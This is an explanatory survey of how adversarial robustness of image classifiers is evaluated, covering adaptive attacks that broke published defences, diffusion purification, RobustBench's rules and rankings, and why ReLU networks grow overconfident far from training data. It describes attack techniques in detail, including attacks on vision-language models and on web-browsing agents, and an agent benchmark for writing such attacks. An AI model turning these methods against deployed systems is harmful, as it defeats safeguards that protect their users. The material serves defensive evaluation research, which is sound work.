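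An adaptive attack assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers make the same assumption about ciphers and keep only the key secret. The guidelines let a defender keep part of the defence secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it with queries. New random numbers drawn for every image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

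Under the guidelines' checklist, for example, doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate, and 10,000 random changes to an image should succeed less often than a gradient attack. Inventors of defences should also release their code and trained networks, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues does not satisfy them all.

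### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Inventors of defences followed this advice, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. The same team then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and at least partly broke every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the inventors had used. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

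One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, tries to recognise adversarial examples by adding noise to the image. It measures the predicted class's lead over each other class, meaning the difference between their logits, and compares it with the average lead over many noisy copies:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[z_y(x+\eta)-z_i(x+\eta)\right]$$

Here y is the predicted class, i another class and η the noise. If noise shrinks the lead by more than a set threshold for any class, the defence rejects the image. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 2, show why it catches standard attacks:

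| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered by PGD | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| Altered as little as possible | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

PGD makes the network far more confident than it is about ordinary photographs. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just beyond the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original label. The defence's inventors had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable but leaves its lead over the others suspiciously large, and few of these attacks succeeded.

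An attacker therefore needs an altered image whose lead and stability are both ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues took a real photograph of another class and used PGD to minimise the squared distance between its logits and the altered image's. This always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected only 17% of the altered images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, compared with a claimed 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They expect logit matching to work less well on adversarially trained networks, where it is hard to imitate another image's logits.

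They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but the results for the thirteen defences they tested are mixed. Without adaptation, AutoAttack completely broke the defences based on fixed class centres and on a diverse ensemble, but it did much worse than the adaptive attack on the defence that keeps only the largest activations. AutoAttack's objective also doesn't include evading a detector, so it can't properly test the defence of Roth and colleagues.

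### Defences that adapt at test time

Fixed attacks have worked less well against defences that run their own optimisation on every image they classify. Some of these defences "purify" the image before passing it to an ordinary network, and others adjust the network itself. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, including Hein, 2022) tested nine of them, using an attack suited to each. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and the l-infinity distance, with ε = 8/255 except in the last row, where it is 2/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence.

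| What the defence does | Computing time | Reported | New attack | Without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Lowers confidence in all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Removes what a detector finds suspicious | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
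| Restores structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

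Four defences made an already robust network weaker, and one made no difference. The remaining four improved weak networks, but the best of them reached only 33.7%, less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. It also multiplied the computing time by 176. Two results are less certain. Croce and colleagues ran the defence that multiplies computing time by 407 on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. They also had to retrain the network in the last row, and they got 34.5% where 50% had been reported.

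Several inventors of defences had run AutoAttack on the network without the defence and then passed the images to the full system. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and on a robust network it fails on most images, so the defence received mostly unaltered images. The network with the differential-equation layer had an accuracy of 60.9% on images from AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues instead used APGD's best attempt for every image, even when that attempt had failed, accuracy was 52.2%.

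The defence that raises confidence could not have helped, because it moves the image towards the class the network already predicts and so leaves the prediction unchanged, apart from rare rounding errors. It only flattens the loss that gradient and score-based attacks follow. The result with RayS, which uses only labels, was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The defence that uses the most computation required a more carefully adapted attack. This defence runs five optimisation steps for each of eleven limits and keeps the best result. A standard shortcut for attacking such a procedure runs it normally but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the intermediate images, so the attack pushed every stage of the purification towards a wrong class. Despite these results, they consider test-time defences promising.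 They recommend comparing each one with the network it builds on, using black-box attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. A defence called DiffPure uses one to clean the input. It first mixes the image x with random noise η,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

where α sets how much of the image survives, then runs the model to remove the noise and classifies the result. The hope is that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise.

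Computing an exact gradient requires working back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's inventors saved memory by solving a second equation backwards in time, but numerical errors can make the resulting gradients inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked a version with fewer denoising steps, which let them compute gradients directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. A related defence, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

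Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack weaker against these defences than plain PGD with gradients averaged over random draws. With AutoAttack, they measured a robust accuracy of 63.60% for DiffPure and 59.53% for the generative defence that needs 176× the computation. PGD reduced the latter to 33.48%, close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate for diffusion purification of 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure for DiffPure.

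Checking each altered image only once, as AutoAttack does, also understates the risk. If an image fools the system in 20% of random draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticised single checks for this reason in *DiffHammer*. A defender can purify the image several times and take a majority vote, which would rarely be wrong for this image.

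Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both cases after correcting faults in earlier gradient code. One fault was a rounding error that made the forward and backward computations use slightly different time steps. Under AutoAttack with the corrected gradients, DiffPure classified 17.19% of 256 CIFAR-10 images correctly in all ten purifications, and 39.45% by majority vote. The majority-vote result is well above zero, so purification adds some robustness, but it is below the 44.04% that AutoAttack measured on the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. A newer defence, MimicDiffusion, fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote. Its inventors' attack had missed the important gradients because the input influences the purified image only indirectly.

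Kassis and colleagues then replaced the l-infinity limit with one based on visible similarity, and made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. This left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13%, even with majority voting. Under the 2019 guidelines this wouldn't count as a break, because the defences were claimed to be robust only to changes within a fixed distance, but it does show that their protection is narrow. *TARO* (2026) reports that a new purification method holds up much better under the same kind of attack, while standard ones fall to 0.0%. But that test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack may still lower the result.

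The shortcut of treating the defence as if it changed nothing works best on simple defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, while a diffusion model alters even a clean image considerably. Simple defences still appear in new settings, such as protecting AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), agents protected by JPEG compression had 40.0% accuracy on 60 web-shop pages under an attack that ignored the compression, and 8.3% under one that accounted for it.

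### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Designing an attack for each defence leaves the question of whether that attack is any good. The 2019 guidelines suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken networks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this idea into a test that changes the defended network just enough to guarantee that an adversarial example exists. For each test image, it works as follows:

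1. Draw random altered images, many of them well within the limit ε and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Run them through all the network's layers except the last.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to put the original and the inner images in class 0 and those at the limit in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, since an unusual scale could itself make an attack fail.
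5. Run the attack on this modified network. Every image at the limit is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If they succeed about as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. For defences with a detector, the planted examples must also escape detection. A second version of the test instead requires examples that the detector catches, because an attack that ignores the detector might otherwise pass.

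Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. All thirteen evaluations turned out to be too weak, and the test flagged eleven of them. Two of those eleven were for defences that nobody had previously broken. On the first defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With this fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted examples, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. A new attack lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

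The two evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack steered the network away from its predicted label instead of the true label, so on misclassified images it sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't catch this because its modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

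An attack that fails the test can also still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed it too, although they had greatly lowered the measured robustness. They may not be the best possible attacks, but even a strong attack can fail if the test is too hard. The difficulty depends on how close the new boundary lies to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the result with random search.

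### New tests for segmentation and vision-language models

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an attack has to change thousands of predictions at once. The usual cross-entropy loss is poorly suited to this because it can reward an attack most for pixels that are already wrong. Lowering the correct class's probability from 1% to 0.01% at such a pixel raises the loss by 4.6, while lowering it from 60% to 40% at another pixel raises the loss by only 0.4, even though this may change the label. Croce, Hein and their Tübingen colleague Naman Singh therefore built a separate ensemble of attacks called SEA. It runs APGD with several losses designed for segmentation, one of which ignores pixels that are already wrong, and keeps the worst result for the network on each image. Tests with SEA showed that evaluations using earlier attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness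 of segmentation networks.

Vision-language models answer in text, so there is often no single correct label to attack. For image captions, Christian Schlarmann, Hein and colleagues attacked several human-written reference captions in turn, using low-precision arithmetic to save time. They then ran a slower full-precision attack only on images whose captions still scored well. They used these tests to evaluate Robust CLIP, an adversarially trained version of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that links images and text. Computing demands still limited the evaluation. According to *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacks covered only 1,000 samples per dataset, and the results for a larger model, LLaVA-13B, are for unaltered images only.

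### How rankings change with the budget

Short attacks save time but can rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image encoders with PGD. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2 percentage points over the same interval. Across all 42 encoders, the result after 10 steps had practically no rank correlation with the further drop by step 200 (−0.006).

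They found that drift, measured in the same short test, was a better warning sign. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Drift is how much further ten steps reduce the margin than one step does, divided by the reduction that the gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts a drop of 4, one step lowers the margin by 3 and ten steps lower it by 5, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If there is only enough computing time to retest 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while choosing by the short test's accuracy finds 5.

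Rankings also depend on ε, because one network may be more robust than another to small changes but less robust to large ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two under l-infinity. They instead rank each network by how far its robust accuracy falls below that of the best tested network at each ε, across the whole range of ε.

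Their ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest change make such curves practical to compute. A simple procedure builds each ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that improves optimality most per query. An attack that adds 2 points of optimality for 200 queries is chosen before one that adds 5 points for 1,000. More queries can tighten the estimate. For the l1 distance, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. But optimality compares an ensemble only with the other attacks in the pool. If a new defence defeats all of them, the measured gap will be small even though the robustness estimate is wrong.

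### Leaving the adaptation to AI agents

If an AI agent could read a paper and its code and then write a suitable attack, adaptive testing would no longer depend on scarce experts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench*, from 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack's success is easy to check automatically, because this only requires classifying the altered images. Finding usable defences was harder, as they could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers that had made it public. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

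Their agent, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. This gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with messy research code. Giving the models the paper that described a working attack didn't help significantly. These agents date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

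Tests have also overestimated how well defences protect language models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a case in which changing the attack's objective raised its success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

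## RobustBench: entry rules, leaderboard and what it has measured

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of time, and the results are hard to compare because each defence faces a different test. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on every network instead and excludes the types of network on which standard attacks tend to fail. Researchers from Tübingen, EPFL, Princeton and Purdue started it in 2020 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. An older site, robust-ml.org, relied entirely on attacks sent in by outsiders. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that too few of these arrived to give a full picture of the field.

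### The three entry rules

RobustBench requires a network's gradients to be generally not zero. If a network first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the image usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Black-box attacks don't need gradients but are usually weaker, and a gradient-based attack would need a smooth approximation of the rounding, designed separately for each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, so this rule probably excludes little of value.

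The network must also give the same output every time for the same image. Averaging gradients over many random draws doesn't always make an attack reliable, and "robust accuracy" no longer means the same thing when the label can change between runs. This rule has a drawback, because randomness can help improve robustness and prove certificates.

The third rule bans networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and an attack usually needs a hand-designed loss. The later study of nine test-time defences supports this rule, since all nine did worse than originally reported.

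Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could discourage research on the excluded designs, and say they will relax them once a reliable standard test exists. Such a test is still missing, as a recent defence shows. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built from coupled oscillators that start in random states, and trained without adversarial examples. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, higher than that of any network in the ranking. But they used AutoAttack's version for random networks, and they cite RobustBench figures only as context. The same version gives 71.29% for DiffPure, the purification defence that Lee and Kim's attack reduced to 46.84%, so the new figure could also be much too high.

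### What the rankings cover

The table gives the leading network for each of the main threat models. The scores come from the documentation for release 1.1.1 of the *RobustBench* software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The number of robust networks comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust and ordinary networks.

| Dataset and distance | ε | Networks | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images |
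|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. Networks may process the images at different resolutions.

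Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker. They measure average accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. In May 2022 the maintainers added an ImageNet set that uses scene geometry to produce more realistic corruptions.

### From submission to listing

A new network goes through these steps:

1. Its developers run the benchmark software, which writes the ordinary accuracy and the AutoAttack result to a file.
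2. They fill in a form on the project's GitHub page. They need a publicly available paper and must share the trained network, although they may do so privately by email.
3. The maintainers repeat the evaluation themselves.
4. They list the network with its architecture, its place of publication and any extra training data. If the developers agree, they also add it to the public collection.

The maintainers may temporarily list a network that they haven't received, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later. Repeating the evaluation gives nearly the same result. Croce and colleagues ran it four times on each of four networks, with different random numbers each time, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points. Each evaluation took 1.6 to 15.1 hours on a single GPU.

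### How outside attacks lower a score

The ranking shows the AutoAttack result next to the lowest robust accuracy any evaluation has found. Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the result through another form. Many corrections are tiny. For example, an additional attack lowered the robust accuracy of a network by Gowal and colleagues from 65.88% to 65.87%.

The network by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations, needed a much larger correction even though it satisfies all three rules. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues' network was the only listed one that triggered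 the warning.

Outside attacks probably also determined which network is currently first on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse modifies a network's internal features after training. Bunzel gives one MeanSparse network a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. The documentation lists it second, with 73.10%, most likely because a stronger attack lowered the score. Each of the six MeanSparse entries across the rankings has a lower score than a listed network with the same architecture but without MeanSparse. This suggests that the method adds little or no real robustness.

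### Findings from the model collection

Anyone can download most of the listed networks and load one with two lines of code. The collection had more than 80 networks in 2021, and the documentation now lists about 200 entries, some of which are for the same network under different threat models. Before RobustBench, researchers often tried new attacks on only two well-known defences per dataset. The two best attacks on one of these defences, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, differed by only 0.03 percentage points, so researchers could hardly tell from that network which attack was better.

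Croce and colleagues used the collection to study how else robust networks differ from ordinary ones. Most of their results are for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks.

Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on corrupted images and on similar photographs from other sources, but this relationship varies with the type of corruption. In an example in the documentation, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of images in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained ones correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%.

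**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was 4% for the ordinary network, 21% on average for the robust ones and as high as 70% for one of them. Nearly all the robust networks were underconfident. Multiplying their logits by a suitable constant removed much of the error, but they remained less well calibrated than the ordinary network.

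Croce and colleagues tested how well networks' confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, which were CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks had a lower AUROC than ordinary networks, and extra training images didn't help them the way they helped ordinary networks. Networks trained against l2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones. A network by Augustin and colleagues did better, but its training also targeted confidence on unfamiliar images.

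Robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under l-infinity attacks. The relative differences generally shrank as average robust accuracy rose, although some training methods, such as MART, increased them.

**Privacy.** In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether an image was in the training set. Some robust networks leaked more of this information than an ordinary network and others leaked less, but the amount was not strongly linked to robust accuracy. It depended mostly on overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training and test images.

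Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition network. Among existing defences, each percentage-point drop in leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points in robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change. When they reversed adversarial training to make a network rely on fragile features, the reconstruction success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. Robustness may therefore make it easier to reconstruct what a class looks like, even if it doesn't make it easier to tell which images were in the training set.

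**Transfer of attacks.** Adversarial examples made for one robust network often fooled other robust networks but worked poorly on ordinary ones. Examples made for ordinary networks transferred well to both kinds. An attacker targeting an unknown ordinary network would therefore do better to make examples for another ordinary network.

### From 59.5% to 73.7% on CIFAR-10

These networks mark the main advances in l-infinity robustness at ε = 8/255. In the architecture names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

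| Network | Robust accuracy | Architecture | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.07% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic |
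| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | Synthetic |

Other entries in the documentation help to separate the effect of extra data from that of network size. The large network of Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% without additional images, so the extra data added almost nine points. With extra data, their smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%, about three points less than the large network did.

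Synthetic images from generative models later replaced the extra photographs. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with synthetic images and the same large architecture. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with images from a better generative model. Peng and colleagues changed the architecture and gained only 0.38 points.

Training now takes a great deal of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their record network on 300 million different synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because adversarial training, with the usual ten attack steps per image, makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

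### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further this approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E', is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both B' and E' depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

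According to the fit, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation. The smaller network reached 71.59%, almost one point more than the larger one, and needs much less computation to run.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, to roughly a billion times the computation used for the record network. It also assumes current training methods and one family of architectures. The conclusion that more computation alone won't solve the problem is much more reliable than the exact figure of 90%.

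### What people see in the altered images

The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions of these images to three members of their team and to GPT-4. The three people named the original class about 64% of the time. If they had recognised all the other images, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

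Some of the altered images no longer seem to show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants named its original class or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

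The 90.46% figure isn't a measure of human robustness, because it comes from only three people on one research team and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The study still challenges Croce and colleagues' assumption that the benchmark's values of ε are small enough to leave the true class unchanged. For about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, 8/255 may be too large when the target is a very robust network.

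### Criticism of the benchmark

Lorenz and colleagues have criticised RobustBench, arguing that its small images and fixed ε make it a poor guide to real attacks. Croce and colleagues partly agree. They write that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use, and that attacks outside the laboratory are usually much more complicated. They consider robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. However, they argue that the threat model is realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, for example to a copyright filter. Robust networks also have other uses, such as learning new tasks and explaining decisions.

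The objection about small images has weakened. On ImageNet, the best listed network from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 38.14%, while the current leader has 59.68%. This gain is larger than the one on CIFAR-10 over a similar period, although the ImageNet ranking has fewer networks and uses half the ε.

The objection to a fixed ε is stronger, since Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of the networks changes with ε. A real attacker can also choose a different kind of change to the input. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When each network was scored on the worst attack against it, accuracy was below random guessing. RobustBench is therefore good evidence of which training methods work best within one threat model, but weak evidence of how secure a deployed system is.

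RobustBench also makes it look as if robust networks lose little ordinary accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the same list, but the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared all 186 robust networks with stronger alternatives and found that the ten most robust ones on CIFAR-10 were on average 5.85 points less accurate than that best network. Compared with ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture, robust networks lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half the networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because no figure for the exact one was available. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

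### Upkeep and use in 2026

RobustBench shows little sign of recent activity, although its website calls the ranking "actively maintained". The latest news item in the documentation dates from May 2022. A February 2026 copy of the Ecosyste.ms entry for RobustBench lists the last code change as 11 months earlier and shows six open issues. In July 2026, Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 network newer than 2024 in the l-infinity ranking. Researchers may therefore have since published better results than the list's record of 73.71%.

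Researchers still use the networks and the test. Bunzel's comparison depends on the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses RobustBench to test a new final layer for existing robust networks. This layer can change its output abruptly and mask gradients, so the evaluation also includes attacks computed on substitute networks, including the original network without the new layer.

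## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data

AutoAttack and similar tests search a small region around a real image. Hein and colleagues instead studied inputs very far from every training image. They proved that for ReLU networks, the most common kind, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof uses the fact that these networks consist of finitely many affine pieces, each defined on a convex region.

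### A network made of affine pieces

A function is affine if each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a ReLU network, the only steps that aren't affine are the ReLU functions, max(0, t), which either pass a number on unchanged (the unit is "on") or replace it with 0 (the unit is "off"). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a chain of affine steps, which is itself affine.

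A tiny network with one input, t, shows this. Its two hidden units output max(0, t) and max(0, t − 1). The logit of "dog" is half the first output, and the logit of "cat" is the second output.

| Region | First unit | Second unit | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t below 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| t from 0 to 1 | on | off | 0.5t | 0 |
| t above 1 | on | on | 0.5t | t − 1 |

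A network with N units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous. For a network with one hidden layer, the affine function in a region is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\Sigma\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2\Sigma W_1)\,x + (W_2\Sigma b_1 + b_2) = Vx + a$$

where the W's are the weights, the b's are constants, and Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The matrix V has one row per class. Deeper networks only add more factors of the same kind.

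The regions are also convex, meaning the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. A unit in the first layer is on where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so a flat boundary divides the input space into two half-spaces, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. The same is true of a later unit once the on/off pattern of the earlier layers is fixed. Each region is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each unit, and any overlap of half-spaces is convex.

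The argument also holds for networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, average or max pooling, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to 0. Meinke and Hein wrote in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) that this class of networks included almost all standard models.

### A ray ends in one region

Multiplying any input x by a number α that grows from 0 traces a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin, passes through x and never ends. For images, the origin is the all-black image, and increasing α makes x brighter.

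As α grows, the ray may pass through several regions, but it eventually stays in one. There are only finitely many regions, so a ray that kept changing region would eventually return to one it had left. This is impossible because each region is convex. If the ray is in a region at α = 3 and again at α = 7, it is also there at every value in between.

### One logit outgrows the others

In that last region, a single affine function gives all the logits. The logit of class k is

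$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for class k. As α grows, each logit follows a straight line with slope $v_k \cdot x$. If class m has the steepest slope, its probability is

$$p_m(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m} e^{\alpha (v_k - v_m)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_m}}$$

The factor $(v_k - v_m)\cdot x$ is negative for every other class, so each exponent falls without limit, the sum goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1. The constants $a_k$ can delay this but not prevent it.

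In the tiny network, the ray through t = 1 enters its last region at α = 1. From there, the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog" is 0.5α − 1. The two classes tie at α = 2. The network's confidence in "cat" is 73.1% at α = 4 and 98.2% at α = 10. It reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 15.8, where the difference between the logits is the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.91. The confidence rises because the logits continue the trend from the edge of the last region, even though the input has not become more like a cat.

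The argument fails if two classes tie for the steepest slope. This happens in every direction if their rows in V are identical, as they are in the tiny network when t is negative. Both logits are then 0, and the confidence stays at 50% however far the input moves in that direction. The theorem therefore requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition unless its output is constant, and they know of no way to train a network to violate it.

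Two different rows can still produce equal slopes for inputs where $(v_k - v_m)\cdot x = 0$. These inputs form a flat slice through the space, like a plane in a room. The slice has no volume, so a randomly chosen direction lies in it with probability zero. This is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input and not for all.

### Why rescaling, rejecting and averaging don't help

The detector that Liang and colleagues proposed uses temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T. In the example, this changes the gap to (0.5α − 1)/T. With T = 10, the network reaches 99.9% confidence at α ≈ 140 instead of 15.8, but its confidence still tends to 100% as α grows. Hein and colleagues add that the detector first changes the input to raise the network's confidence, which makes it even less suited to detecting inputs far from the training data.

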